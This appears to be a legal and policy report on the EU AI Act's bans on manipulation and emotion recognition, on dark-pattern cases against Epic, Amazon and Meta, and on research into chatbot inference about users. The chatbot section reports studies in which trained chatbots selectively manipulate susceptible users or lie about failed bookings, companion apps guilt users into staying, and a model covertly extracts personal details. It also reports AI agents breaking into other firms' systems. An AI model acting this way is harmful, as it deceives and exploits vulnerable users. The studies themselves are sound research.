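Article 5(1)(f), by contrast, prohibits AI systems that infer the emotions of people at work or in educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. An authority need not show manipulation, a changed decision or any harm. The ban is the clearest example in the AI Act of a rule that applies at the inference, the second of the five steps from log to harm.

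The ban is strict because employees and students depend on the people who would be watching them, so they can rarely refuse, and because the science is doubtful. People express emotions differently across cultures, and one person may express the same emotion differently on different days.

In applying the ban, the European Commission draws the following distinctions:

| Outside the ban | Inside the ban |
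|---|---|
| A call centre tracks its customers' anger by voice | The same call centre tracks its employees' anger |
| Someone learns a language at home with an app that recognises emotions | A school requires its students to use that app |
| Exam software follows students' eyes to catch cheating | The software also detects how anxious they are |
| A system warns a driver who is tired | A system looks for burnout among office staff |

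The last row follows from the Act's treatment of tiredness as a physical state rather than an emotion. The rule against inference also prohibits some helpful uses. An employer who used AI to detect burnout in order to help employees would break the law, since the Commission does not accept general monitoring of well-being or stress as a medical purpose. The exception for medical reasons covers uses such as a device that helps an autistic employee read colleagues' emotions. The legislators evidently judged that employers would misuse such inferences, or that employees would fear misuse, often enough to justify giving up the helpful uses. Whether the same judgement should extend beyond work and school is a separate debate.

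The text of (f) does not mention biometric data, but the Commission limits the ban to inferences from such data, by analogy with the Act's definition of an emotion recognition system. Biometric data include faces, voices, gestures and typing rhythm. The ban therefore stops an employer from using AI to infer that an employee is angry from how she types, but does not cover inferring it from what she wrote. Language models readily infer moods from text, so the limitation leaves out what may now be the easiest method.

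Everywhere else, recognising emotions from biometric data is generally a high-risk use. Providers must manage risks, document how their systems work, keep logs, and make accuracy testing and human oversight possible. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027. The postponement does not affect the separate duty to tell people that an emotion recognition system is operating on them.

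The shopping app can stay outside these rules as long as it uses only purchase times, returns and reactions to screens. If it began to infer excitement from the speed and rhythm of a customer's taps, it would probably become an emotion recognition system. Emotion recognition in online marketing is lawful in principle, even from keystrokes, as long as it does not amount to harmful manipulation or exploitation and complies with other EU laws. Until December 2027, a shop that infers customers' emotions from their taps must tell them so, but has few other duties under the AI Act.

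### Whether the threshold is too high

The Future of Privacy Forum concludes that the first two bans set a high threshold with some highly subjective elements. It particularly doubts the Commission's view that subliminal techniques include those that affect how people form values and opinions, because an authority would struggle to measure such an effect. The number of conditions adds to the difficulty, since an authority must prove all of them and a company needs to win on only one. If an authority had an independent 70% chance of proving each of four contested points, it would prove all four only about a quarter of the time. The real odds are better because the evidence on the four points overlaps.

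The Act also has a gap for chatbots. In the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the first official review of the bans, one member state asked whether self-help chatbots that give emotional support but are not medical devices should be classed as high-risk. The Commission answered that Article 5 may cover the most harmful ones, but most of the others do not fit any category on the high-risk list. A chatbot that does moderate harm to many unhappy people could therefore escape both the ban and the high-risk duties, and be subject to little more than the duty to disclose that it is a machine. The Commission promised to monitor AI companions, dark patterns and addictive design. It also noted calls for a wider ban on emotion recognition, for example in migration, but saw no immediate need for one.

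One argument for the serious harm threshold is that Article 5 bans practices in every sector, and a company cannot justify a banned practice by arguing that its benefits outweigh the harm. Without the threshold, the ban might cover a chatbot that helps people stop smoking through techniques they do not notice, or a training exercise that tricks employees with fake phishing e-mails, both of which the Commission gives as examples of harmless manipulation. The Commission also points out that consumer law has no such threshold and still applies alongside the Act, so a practice that Article 5 permits may be unfair under the 2005 directive.

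That is a good reason to keep an outright ban narrow, but it depends on other laws to deal with the practices left over, and they may not. The 2005 directive still uses the average consumer as the standard for most selling, and the Digital Services Act's ban on manipulative interfaces excludes practices that the directive covers, so the shopping app could plausibly avoid the prohibitions in all three laws.

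Legislators have since banned some AI systems without using the threshold. The Commission's review concluded that Article 5(1)(a) and (b) did not cover systems that produce fake nude pictures of real people, because the systems do not manipulate the victims into any behaviour. The 2026 amendment left the wording of (a), (b) and (f) unchanged but added bans on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images and child sexual abuse material. According to Osborne Clarke, authorities do not have to prove distorted behaviour or significant harm under these new bans. The bans apply if the system is intended to generate such material, or if such output is reasonably foreseeable and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. Such a rule is easier to write for these pictures than for manipulation, because almost everyone agrees that the pictures have no legitimate use. Still, a test based on foreseeable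 output and missing safeguards could also suit manipulative systems.

### Enforcement since August 2026

A company that breaks one of the bans risks a fine of up to 35 million euros or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to an authority, so the shopping app's customer could do so without proving that she is a victim. The AI Act itself does not entitle her to compensation.

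Sources disagree about when enforcement began. The Future of Privacy Forum gives 2 August 2025, which was also the deadline for member states to designate their authorities. The European Commission's review says the enforcement rules started a year later, and its press release *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirms that work began on 2 August 2026. The bans were therefore law for eighteen months without a working system to enforce them.

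Who enforces the bans depends on who made the system and where it runs. The European Commission enforces them through its AI Office when one company supplies both a general-purpose model and the system built on it, or when the system is part of a very large platform or search engine. A separate supervisor covers the EU's own institutions, and national authorities handle the rest. A national authority would investigate the shopping app if it is an ordinary shop. If it became a very large marketplace, the AI Office would take over, and the Commission would enforce both the AI Act and the Digital Services Act against its timers.

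Many national authorities were slow to appear. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found that by March 2026 the Commission had listed single points of contact for only eight of the 27 member states. The Commission's own procedures are also unfinished. On 12 October 2026 it published draft rules for its investigations (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). Under the draft, the Commission would have five years to impose a fine, and certain investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years. The Commission planned to adopt the rules by the end of 2026.

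The AI Office's first known actions concern other parts of the Act. On 24 August 2026 it sent formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In October 2026, Euronews reported on an inquiry into incidents at AI laboratories (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*). *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) identifies the companies as OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had broken into other firms' systems, and reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers this.

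By early December 2026, no authority appears to have announced a fine or a formal case under Article 5(1)(a), (b) or (f). Four months is a short time for an investigation, so the lack of announced cases is weak evidence of how many companies break the bans. The European Commission wants at least a year of practical experience before it judges whether the bans work, and it will watch how national authorities interpret significant financial harm in cases of AI-assisted fraud. Their interpretations would also indicate how they might treat the case of the shopping app's customer and her 720 euros.

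## Dark-pattern and unfair-practice cases, 2022 to 2026

Regulators have won large cases over manipulative design under laws older than the AI Act. In most of these cases, every user saw nearly the same screen, and the best evidence against the companies came from their own records.

### Fortnite's buttons

Epic Games makes *Fortnite*, a free video game that makes money by selling costumes and dance moves for players' characters. In December 2022 the FTC accused Epic of charging players for things they didn't mean to buy. A single button press completed a purchase, and the button layout was inconsistent and confusing. According to the FTC, players were charged while waking the game from sleep mode, waiting at a loading screen, or pressing the wrong button when trying to preview an item. Until 2018, children could also buy V-Bucks, the game's currency, without any action by the cardholder.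 Epic locked the accounts of customers who disputed charges with their credit card companies, which cut off access to everything they had bought.

Kelley Drye's *Two Epic Cases from the FTC*, a law firm's analysis, notes that the complaint contained two counts. Both alleged unfairness, and the facts fit the three conditions of that test well. The unwanted charges to players ran to hundreds of millions of dollars, players could hardly avoid purchases they did not know they were making, and only Epic seems to have benefited. The FTC also did not need to show that the design had distorted players' decisions to buy, because these players had not decided to buy anything.

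Epic had received more than a million complaints, and its employees had warned that "huge" numbers of users were being wrongly charged. The FTC also alleged that the company used internal testing to make the cancel and refund features harder to find. The FTC's guidance for businesses describes a refund button hidden under the "Settings" tab. Companies routinely test button placement, but a test becomes damaging evidence if the company then chooses the place where the fewest users find the button.

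Epic Games agreed to pay $245 million in refunds under an order that the FTC made final in March 2023. The order bars Epic from charging people through dark patterns or without their affirmative consent. Epic paid another $275 million in a separate case about children's privacy.

### Amazon Prime and the "Iliad"

The FTC sued Amazon in 2023 over the sign-up and cancellation processes for Prime, its subscription for faster shipping, video and discounts. It alleged that confusing screens led millions of people to enrol without knowing it. One button for declining read "No, I don't want Free Shipping", which made refusing the subscription look like refusing a free offer. Dabo (2025), in *Amazon to pay $2.5bn over Prime sign-up and cancellation practices*, lists the enrolment routes that the FTC challenged, including the page for choosing a shipping option and the single-page checkout. Amazon's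 staff called the cancellation process "Iliad", and customers had to confirm on three pages that they wanted to leave, according to LaPresse's *US, Amazon to pay 2.5 billion for misleading Prime subscriptions* (2025).

The FTC's case against Amazon relied partly on the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA), a 2010 law on subscriptions that renew automatically. It requires sellers to disclose the terms clearly, get informed consent before charging, and provide a simple way to stop the charges. Shortly before the trial, the judge ruled that Amazon had broken this law by taking customers' billing details before disclosing Prime's terms. Goodwin's *FTC Settles with Amazon over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships* (2025) reports that he also rejected Amazon's defence that the law was too vague.

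The FTC obtained documents in which Amazon staff said that "subscription driving is a bit of a shady world" and that leading people into unwanted subscriptions was "an unspoken cancer". Besides their effect on a jury, such remarks matter because a company owes civil penalties for breaking ROSCA only if it knew, or in the circumstances must have known, that its conduct was unlawful. Without evidence of knowledge, the FTC could have sought refunds, but the penalty would have been in doubt.

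Amazon settled for $2.5 billion in September 2025, a few days into the trial. Of this, $1 billion was a civil penalty and $1.5 billion was for refunds to an estimated 35 million customers, or about $43 each. Amazon must also provide a clear button for declining Prime and let people cancel as easily as they joined. It admitted no wrongdoing and said that the company and its executives had "always followed the law" (Smith, 2025, *Amazon to pay $2.5 billion, one of the largest FTC settlements*).

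### Countdowns and impulsive children

The Netherlands Authority for Consumers and Markets (ACM) also brought a case over *Fortnite*, but it concerned pressure to buy rather than accidental purchases. In 2024, the ACM announced that it had fined Epic 1,125,000 euros for two practices and ordered the company to stop a third.

The first practice was a false deadline. Epic displayed a 24-hour countdown beside sets of costumes in its in-game shop. ACM's *Decision of the Netherlands Authority for Consumers and Markets* (2023) reports that, of 60 such sets recorded by officials, half stayed on sale for longer than a day. Officials counted the exact time for 14 of them, and it averaged 15 days. The second practice was urging children to buy, through messages such as "Get it now" and "Grab it" on bright, preselected buttons. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive lists both practices as unfair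 in all circumstances, so ACM did not have to prove that they changed anyone's behaviour.

The third practice is the most relevant to modelling weaknesses, because ACM did not rely on a false statement or a listed practice. In two other sections of the shop, Epic offered between 30 and 90 items a day out of thousands. Some disappeared at midnight, and children could not tell in advance which. Labels such as "rare" and "legendary" reflected an item's price more than how often it was on sale. A child who played after school had only a few hours before bedtime to decide. ACM found that this combination of complexity and time pressure fell short of professional diligence, which in its view forbids traders to abuse known weaknesses in consumers' behaviour.

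ACM judged all three practices by their effect on the average child under 18. Epic's marketing, licensed toys and cartoonish design showed that it aimed the game at children or could at least foresee its appeal to them. As evidence that children are susceptible to such practices, ACM relied on published research about impulsivity and the fear of missing out. Epic objected that several of the studies were only correlational, that one was a thesis based on online comments, and that another was an article for readers aged 8 to 15. ACM conceded most of these points but thought the research as a whole made the effect plausible. The studies suggest that scarcity increases sales, but they provide little evidence of how much it did so in *Fortnite*. Epic later replaced the separate timers with a single clock, and its sales before and after that change would be much better evidence.

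On 14 January 2026 the District Court of Rotterdam rejected Epic's appeal on every point. By then Epic no longer contested the finding on misleading timers or the size of the fines, according to ACM's *Ruling of the District Court of Rotterdam* (2026). The legal commentary *Dutch court upholds Fortnite fine for UCPD violations* (2026) explains that ACM had to make it sufficiently plausible that the practices had influenced children, but did not have to prove it. The court cited research in which 37% of children who played this version of the game made purchases, and many regretted them.

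Those figures do not show that the timers caused any purchases, since some children would have bought costumes anyway. In *Compass Banca*, the CJEU required authorities to duly establish that a practice distorts decisions, and a higher court might find that plausibility does not meet that standard. But the directive covers practices that are merely likely to distort behaviour, and children are less able to resist pressure than the adult borrowers in *Compass Banca*. Epic could have appealed to the highest Dutch court for such matters, but there appears to be no report that it did.

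### Orders against inferences

The FTC has also acted against data brokers, which buy and resell personal information, for what they inferred about people.

In August 2022 the FTC sued Kochava, a broker that sold location data from hundreds of millions of phones. Buyers could trace a phone to an abortion clinic, a place of worship or a shelter for abuse victims. A federal judge in Idaho first dismissed the complaint because the FTC had not shown that injury was likely enough. The agency amended it, adding that Kochava sorted people into audience segments by traits such as their political associations or whether they were expecting a child. In February 2024 the judge let the case go ahead, accepting that an invasion of privacy could itself be a substantial injury. In cases about inference, the FTC may therefore not have to wait until someone acts on the information.

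Two orders from December 2024, made final the following month, went further. In its complaint against Gravy Analytics, the FTC treated the sale of sensitive inferences as a separate unfair practice. The company had inferred people's medical decisions, religious views and political activities from their movements. The FTC made a similar charge against Mobilewalla for targeting people by sensitive characteristics, for example by building an audience of pregnant women from visits to pregnancy centres. The Gravy order requires the company to delete its historic location data and the products it developed from them.

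An impulsivity score that stays inside a shopping app is harder for regulators to challenge than the brokers' sales. The brokers sold inferences about people's health, religion and politics to strangers, who could use them to stalk or discriminate against those people. Both companies also settled, so no court has decided whether selling an inference is unfair in itself.

Commissioner Andrew Ferguson, who became chairman in January 2025, supported the charges about selling precise location data without consent but dissented from those about sensitive characteristics. He thought the statute does not limit how someone may analyse lawfully acquired data or what they may infer from it. The text of the statute gives his argument some support, since it prohibits practices that injure people and does not mention analysis. But some of the worst injuries in these cases depended on analysis, because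 a list of coordinates harms few people until somebody works out which of them are clinics.

That same January, FTC staff published early findings on *surveillance pricing*, the use of personal data to set prices or offers for individuals. They had studied documents from suppliers of pricing tools, who together had at least 250 clients, from grocers to clothing shops. The tools could draw on a person's location, browsing history and even mouse movements. In one example, a shopper profiled as a new parent sees the more expensive baby thermometers first. The staff used hypothetical examples to protect confidential information, so the findings show what the tools can do but not how often retailers use them to exploit weaknesses. Ferguson objected to publishing the findings so early.

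### Social media on trial

American claims against social media companies usually challenge the design of the service, because federal law largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post. In a private case in Los Angeles, a young woman said she had become addicted to Meta's and Google's platforms as a child. In 2026 a jury held both companies liable for harming her mental health and awarded $6 million. The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, as Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* reports. Both companies appealed in July, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) and a second report, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

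A larger trial began in Oakland on 18 August. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey argued that Meta had harmed children by preying on the vulnerability of young brains, according to the Associated Press' *Trial for Meta begins with states arguing its platforms preyed on vulnerability* (2026). The Irish Times' *US states accuse Meta of hiding research on teen social media addiction* (2026) quotes one internal document describing young users as "the best ones" and another describing teenagers as "hooked". The states also accused Meta of collecting data on children under 13 without their parents' consent.

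Eight days later Meta settled with more than fifty attorneys general, denying the allegations and admitting no wrongdoing. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) puts the guaranteed payments at $12 billion. Roughly $5 billion more depends on TikTok, YouTube and Snap accepting comparable duties. Meta agreed to limit teenagers' daily time and night-time access, hide like counts by default, and offer teenagers a non-personalised feed. The agreement does not address infinite scroll or affect the claims of individuals and school districts. It was subject to court approval (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta*, 2026).

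The settlement's most useful term for systems that adapt to each user may be the requirement for an independent auditor, who will have access to Meta's staff, systems and raw data. Such data could show whether the feed treats some teenagers differently from others. But the auditor's job is to check compliance with the settlement, Meta does not have to follow the auditor's recommendations, and the public may never see the reports.

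A settlement also sets no precedent. *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (Jackson, 2026) reports criticism that some of the terms would not survive constitutional scrutiny if a law or a court had imposed them. If so, a state legislature cannot simply copy them into a statute.

### When every customer sees a different screen

Epic's and Amazon's records were so valuable because the companies knew things their customers could not. Epic had a million complaints, while each player saw only one strange charge. The companies also had the results of design tests, which customers could not see. But the screens described in those records were shown to everybody, or in the same form to large groups, so an authority could show a judge a screenshot and ask what a reasonable person would make of it.

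Personalisation changes what an authority has to find out.

| What must be shown | One interface for everyone | A different one for each customer |
|---|---|---|
| What a customer saw | A screenshot is usually enough | Records of each customer's visits |
| How the company chose it | Seldom matters | The rule or model that picked the screen |
| What effect it had | A comparison of versions across all users | A comparison of similar customers, with chance deciding who saw which version |
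| Who should get a refund | People who used a particular page | People whom the records identify as targets |

The effect is the easiest of these to get wrong. Suppose that the shopping app's low scorers never see the countdown timer and buy on 2 visits in 100. High scorers see it and buy on 9. An investigator who compared the two groups would find a difference of seven percentage points. But high scorers would buy on 4 visits in 100 even without the timer, so the difference has two parts:

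9 − 2 = (9 − 4) + (4 − 2) = 5 + 2.

The timer accounts for five of the seven points, and the other two exist because impulsive people buy more anyway. The company could argue that its customers' impulsiveness explains all seven. To refute this, the investigator needs the high scorers' purchase rate without the timer, which is 4 per hundred visits. That figure is available only if the app sometimes withheld the timer from high scorers, preferably at random. The company might also quote the average over all its customers. If high scorers make a tenth of the visits, the timer adds only half a purchase per hundred visits overall, which looks harmless.

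Knowledge is also harder to prove. Amazon employees discussed the screens and wrote down their doubts, but a model that tries thousands of combinations and keeps the profitable ones leaves no such correspondence. The FTC can establish unfairness without proving intent, so the lack of records would not defeat its case, but the agency might lose a penalty that depends on knowledge. To win that penalty, it would have to show that somebody at the company saw the pattern in returns or complaints and left the model running.

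Private claimants would also have trouble suing as a group. American courts generally allow large groups to sue together for damages only if the questions they share outweigh those that differ from person to person, and a company could argue that no two customers saw the same screens. The claimants' best reply is probably to challenge the rule for choosing the screens, which is the same for all customers. This works best when the rule is explicit. "Show a timer to anyone above 70" is easy to explain to a jury, and a court could use the same cutoff to decide who gets a refund. If the rule is implicit in a model, the claimants would first need an expert to describe it.

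### What the FTC can do, and whether it punishes persuasion

The FTC sued Amazon under Democratic leadership and settled under Republican leadership, so subscription traps seem to be a priority for both parties. The law firm Alston & Bird (2025) read the settlement as a sign of continued scrutiny. Under Ferguson, the agency has also focused on children and opened an inquiry into companion chatbots. Neither the focus on subscriptions nor the focus on children extends naturally to retail systems that learn when an adult shopper is impulsive.

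The FTC's power to recover money depends on which law it uses. The Supreme Court held in 2021, in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, that the agency cannot use its general power to seek injunctions to obtain refunds in court. It can still get refunds and penalties under specific laws such as ROSCA, which is one reason subscription cases are attractive to it. Otherwise, to get refunds, it must usually win an administrative case and then persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known the practice was dishonest or fraudulent. The agency has also had trouble writing new rules. In July 2025 a federal appeals court struck down its "click-to-cancel" rule, which would have made subscriptions easier to end, because the FTC had skipped a required cost-benefit analysis.

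Companies complain that authorities are punishing ordinary persuasion. Shops have always set deadlines and displayed the profitable choice prominently. Epic said that ACM's decision contained "significant factual errors" and required changes that would make the game worse for players, according to PocketGamer.biz's *Epic Games hit with €1.1m fine for unfair commercial practices in Netherlands*. Amazon made a related argument in its vagueness defence, that a company cannot obey the law if it cannot tell a lawful nudge from an unlawful one.

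The complaint is weak against the American cases on Epic and Amazon. A button that charges people while their game is loading does not persuade them of anything, and neither does a subscription they never knew about. The complaint is also weak against a clock that shows a false deadline. It has more force against ACM's third finding, because rotating stock and daily offers are common in retail, and "professional diligence" gives a designer little idea of where the limit is. ACM ordered the company to change that practice but did not fine it. This seems a fair way to apply an open standard for the first time, because the company learns what the standard requires before it has to pay for a breach.

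### The shopping app after these cases

The app's one-tap payment button may be a bigger legal risk than its timer. If users with high scores often cancel within seconds of a tap, some of them probably never meant to buy, and the FTC could bring a case much like the one it brought against Epic. The company's log of quick cancellations would serve as evidence, as the million complaints to Epic did.

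The timer is harder to challenge because it is accurate, the customer decides to buy, and ROSCA does not apply without a subscription. The location-data orders help the FTC a little, since they treat the use of some inferences as unfair, but Ferguson's dissent suggests the agency would not want to extend them to a retailer's own purchase records.

ACM's third finding is a better model because it covers true statements that put pressure on people with a known weakness. The A/B test is stronger evidence than anything in the Dutch decision, and the score makes the effect easy to foresee. But an adult who sees one jacket, one discount and one deadline faces a much simpler choice than a child in *Fortnite*'s shop. ACM would have to persuade a court that the secret timing can substitute for that complexity, and that the court should judge the practice by its effect on the average adult with a high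 score.

New York offers her modest protection. Since November 2025, sellers there have had to disclose when an algorithm sets a price using a customer's personal data. The law probably covers the app, because only high scorers receive the discount. But Rossi and colleagues warn that adding information to a screen can lead people to read less of it. The customer would also learn from the notice only that the app had used her personal data, not that it had scored her impulsivity.

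## What chatbots infer about users and what they do with it, 2023 to 2026

People often describe their state of mind to a chatbot, whereas a shopping app must infer it from taps, timers and returned parcels. Since 2023, researchers have tested what language models can infer from what users write, whether training can teach the models to exploit it, and whether people then behave differently. Much of the case for regulating chatbots rests on these experiments, which provide far stronger evidence for some fears than for others.

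### Personal details in ordinary text

For *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues collected 520 public Reddit profiles and read the comments to label eight attributes, including location, income and relationship status. They then asked nine language models to infer the same attributes from the comments. OpenAI's GPT-4 did best. Its first guess matched the label in 85.5% of cases, ranging from 98% for sex to 63% for income. In one illustration, a writer complains of waiting for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 infers that the writer lives in Melbourne, where drivers use that manoeuvre. After anonymising software had removed every place name it could detect, GPT-4 still got the location right about 55% of the time, compared with 86% before.

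The researchers assigned the labels from their own reading and could label only what they could infer. The 85.5% therefore measures how often GPT-4 agreed with a careful reader about people who had revealed something about themselves.

Staab and colleagues also had GPT-4 play a chatbot that makes friendly conversation while secretly trying to learn a user's home, age and sex. For ethical reasons, they used a second copy of GPT-4 as the user instead of real people, and instructed it to reveal none of these details. Over 224 conversations, the chatbot guessed correctly 59.2% of the time.

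Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, obtained complete ChatGPT histories from 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan and asked the participants about themselves. They removed messages in which users openly stated traits such as age or gender, then had an open model infer these traits from the rest. The model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket on a measure that combines missed and false identifications, where 1 is perfect. Its mistakes followed stereotypes. It tended to take technical questions as a sign that the user was a man, so it classed half of the women as men. It put nobody aged 45 or over in the correct age bracket.

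### Personality, mood and impulse

Temperament and mood are more useful to a manipulator than age or country, but harder for models to infer. *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?* (Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey, 2026) describes a text classifier trained on 62,090 ChatGPT conversations from 668 people. The classifier sorted each person into one of three levels on each of five standard personality traits and beat chance "in multiple cases". Accuracy reached 61% at best and improved with longer histories, according to *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds* (Desmarais, 2026). Random guessing would be right 33% of the time if the three groups were equally large.

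Results also depend on whether the chatbot can steer the conversation. *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (2024) found that a GPT-4 chatbot inferred personality best when instructed to draw out relevant information. Its estimates then had an average correlation of 0.44 with people's measured traits, which means they accounted for about 19% (0.44 squared) of the variation between people. In *Evaluating LLM Alignment on Personality Inference from Real-World Interview Data*, Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2025) had models read interview transcripts instead. Every correlation was below 0.26, so the estimates accounted for less than 7% of the variation.

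*Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025) found that simple classifiers could detect the emotion in a user's message from a model's internal state, and that traces of the emotion lasted for hundreds of word fragments into the reply. But the emotion in a message is only indirect evidence of the writer's current mood.

No published study appears to have tested whether a model can infer impulsivity from conversation. The nearest trait in the ChatGPT study is probably conscientiousness, which includes self-discipline, and Desmarais reports that the classifier performed poorly on it. But a chatbot may not need to infer much. Zaman and Garimella found that users had volunteered personal information in 34.5% of the 1.24 million messages they examined. A rule limited to inferences would not cover vulnerabilities that users state themselves, for example by typing "I can't stop spending".

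### The user model inside a chatbot

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, looked inside a chatbot for an implicit model of its user. They chose a version of Llama 2, a model from Meta whose internal calculations outsiders can inspect. Language models wrote 13,900 conversations for them, with invented users of known age, gender, education or socioeconomic status. After each conversation the researchers added a phrase such as "I think the age of this user is", and recorded the 5,120 numbers that represented the text at a given stage of the model's processing. They then fitted a *probe*, a formula of the form

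p = σ(θ · x),

where x is the list of recorded numbers, θ is a list of weights learned from the examples, and σ converts the result into a probability. The best probes identified the attribute correctly in 94% to 98% of conversations that they had not seen before.

A chatbot might hold such information without using it. To check, the researchers wrote a separate set of 30 questions for each attribute and compared the answers after shifting the internal numbers towards one group or another. GPT-4 correctly matched the answers to their settings in at least 93% of cases. The unaltered chatbot suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but after the researchers set the user's status to low, it claimed there were no direct flights.

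When 19 people tried the system, the probes were right about their age, gender and education 78% of the time after six turns, but were less accurate for women than for men. The study covered only Llama 2 and a small, highly educated group, and it did not look for loneliness or impulsivity. It does establish that a chatbot can form an implicit model of a user, including their social status, without being asked to, and that this model can affect what the chatbot tells them.

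### How training on approval singled out a minority

Companies can train chatbots on users' ratings, which cost nothing to collect. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what such training does when a few users reward harmful replies. In their main test, the chatbot acted as a therapist.

1. The chatbot, a small Llama 3 model with ordinary safety training, receives a description of a user who wants to do something harmful, such as return to drugs. The description hints either that he depends on the chatbot or that he makes up his own mind.
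2. It writes replies that vary at random. Nearly all are sound, but some are slightly more indulgent than others.
3. Another language model plays the user and rates the replies. The dependent user approves of encouragement, and the independent user approves of sound advice.
4. Training makes approved replies more likely after similar text and rejected ones less likely. Because that text includes the hints, the chatbot learns to treat the two kinds of user differently.
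5. The researchers repeat the process with the updated chatbot. Its replies to dependent users are now more indulgent to begin with, so even more indulgent ones appear and win approval.

An invented example shows why a small minority is enough. Suppose that 2% of users are dependent. Independent users approve of sound advice 80% of the time and of encouragement 10% of the time, while dependent users approve of them 20% and 90% of the time. The average approval is then

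- sound advice for everyone: 0.98 × 0.80 + 0.02 × 0.20 = 0.788
- encouragement for everyone: 0.98 × 0.10 + 0.02 × 0.90 = 0.116
- encouragement for dependent users only: 0.98 × 0.80 + 0.02 × 0.90 = 0.802.

Manipulating every user would sharply lower a chatbot's ratings, but manipulating only the dependent users raises them slightly, and training rewards even a small gain. Williams and colleagues found this selective behaviour when 2% of users were susceptible. It also appeared when those users were not described as gullible.

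The trained chatbot scored no worse than the original on public tests for flattery and toxic language, but those tests did not contain the hints that triggered the behaviour. Even in a random sample of users, only about 20 in every thousand would be susceptible, so the average rate of harm could be low even if the chatbot consistently harmed them.

Two remedies worked only partly. Adding safety examples, up to three quarters of the training data, improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harm. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In a separate booking task, however, a chatbot that had learned to lie about failed bookings learned with this filter to talk customers out of booking instead.

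All the users in these experiments were simulated, and the researchers decided how the susceptible ones would vote. The results therefore show what training does if such people exist, but not how many there are. Williams and colleagues reply that their argument holds even if there are only a few, which seems reasonable. There is also some evidence from a real product, ChatGPT. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made it excessively flattering. OpenAI later said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed, and that the update had done well in its own tests. But the flattery was widespread, and OpenAI did not report that ChatGPT had singled out a vulnerable minority.

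Later research has compared groups of users instead of averaging across all users. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) used simulated users with conditions such as depression, mania and psychosis. Chatbots gave them significantly more worrying replies than they gave healthy simulated users who made the same kinds of requests. This does not necessarily show exploitation, because a conversation with someone in a psychotic episode can go wrong in more ways.

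### What companion apps reply to a goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) provides the best evidence of manipulation by products on the market. The researchers had GPT-4o pose as a user of six companion apps, exchange four messages with a character and then say goodbye. They collected 200 replies from each app and counted those that used guilt, curiosity or pressure to keep the user in the conversation.

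| App | Manipulative replies |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the first five is 37.4%, and including Flourish, a wellness app that scored zero, lowers it to about 31%. Flourish's score shows that a companion app can work without these replies. The other figures do not show whether anyone designed the behaviour. On three of the apps, the researchers picked popular characters at random, so a clingy reply may come from the character's script.

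To measure the effect, the researchers built their own chatbot and had 1,161 people talk to it for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. People who received a polite farewell stayed another 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages on average. When the chatbot instead wrote "before you go, I want to say one more thing", they stayed 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. Curiosity, not enjoyment, explained the difference. In a second experiment, the line worked as well after five minutes as after 15, so the effect did not depend on a long relationship.

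In another survey, possessive lines such as "Please don't leave, I need you!" made people more inclined to quit the app, but promising one more thing did not. Market pressure may therefore eliminate the crudest tactics and leave the most effective one in use.

About 80 extra seconds is a short time, and the participants were paid volunteers using an unfamiliar chatbot. The experiments did not measure how repeated appeals affect a lonely person over several months. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026), which analysed users' own accounts, found that loneliness was common among people who felt addicted to companion chatbots, but such accounts cannot establish what caused the attachment. The tactic De Freitas and colleagues tested needed no psychological profile, because the chatbot only had to recognise a goodbye and everyone in the same test group received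 the same message.

### Whether a profile makes a message more persuasive

Studies disagree about how much more persuasive a model becomes when it knows whom it is talking to. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Salvi and colleagues as evidence that personalisation raises the odds of persuasion by 81.2%. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes what appears to be the same experiment as a comparison between human debaters and GPT-4 with demographic information about its opponents. If that description is right, the figure combines the effect of the information with any advantage GPT-4 has over human debaters. The figure is also an increase in odds, so if 30% of people would otherwise change their minds, the share would rise to about 44%.

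*Sensed but Not Told* also cites large studies that found little benefit from tailoring over strong generic prompts. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people and found that personalisation increased persuasion much less than how developers trained and prompted the models. Earlier evidence on tailoring was thin. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one earlier study that had explicitly used personalisation.

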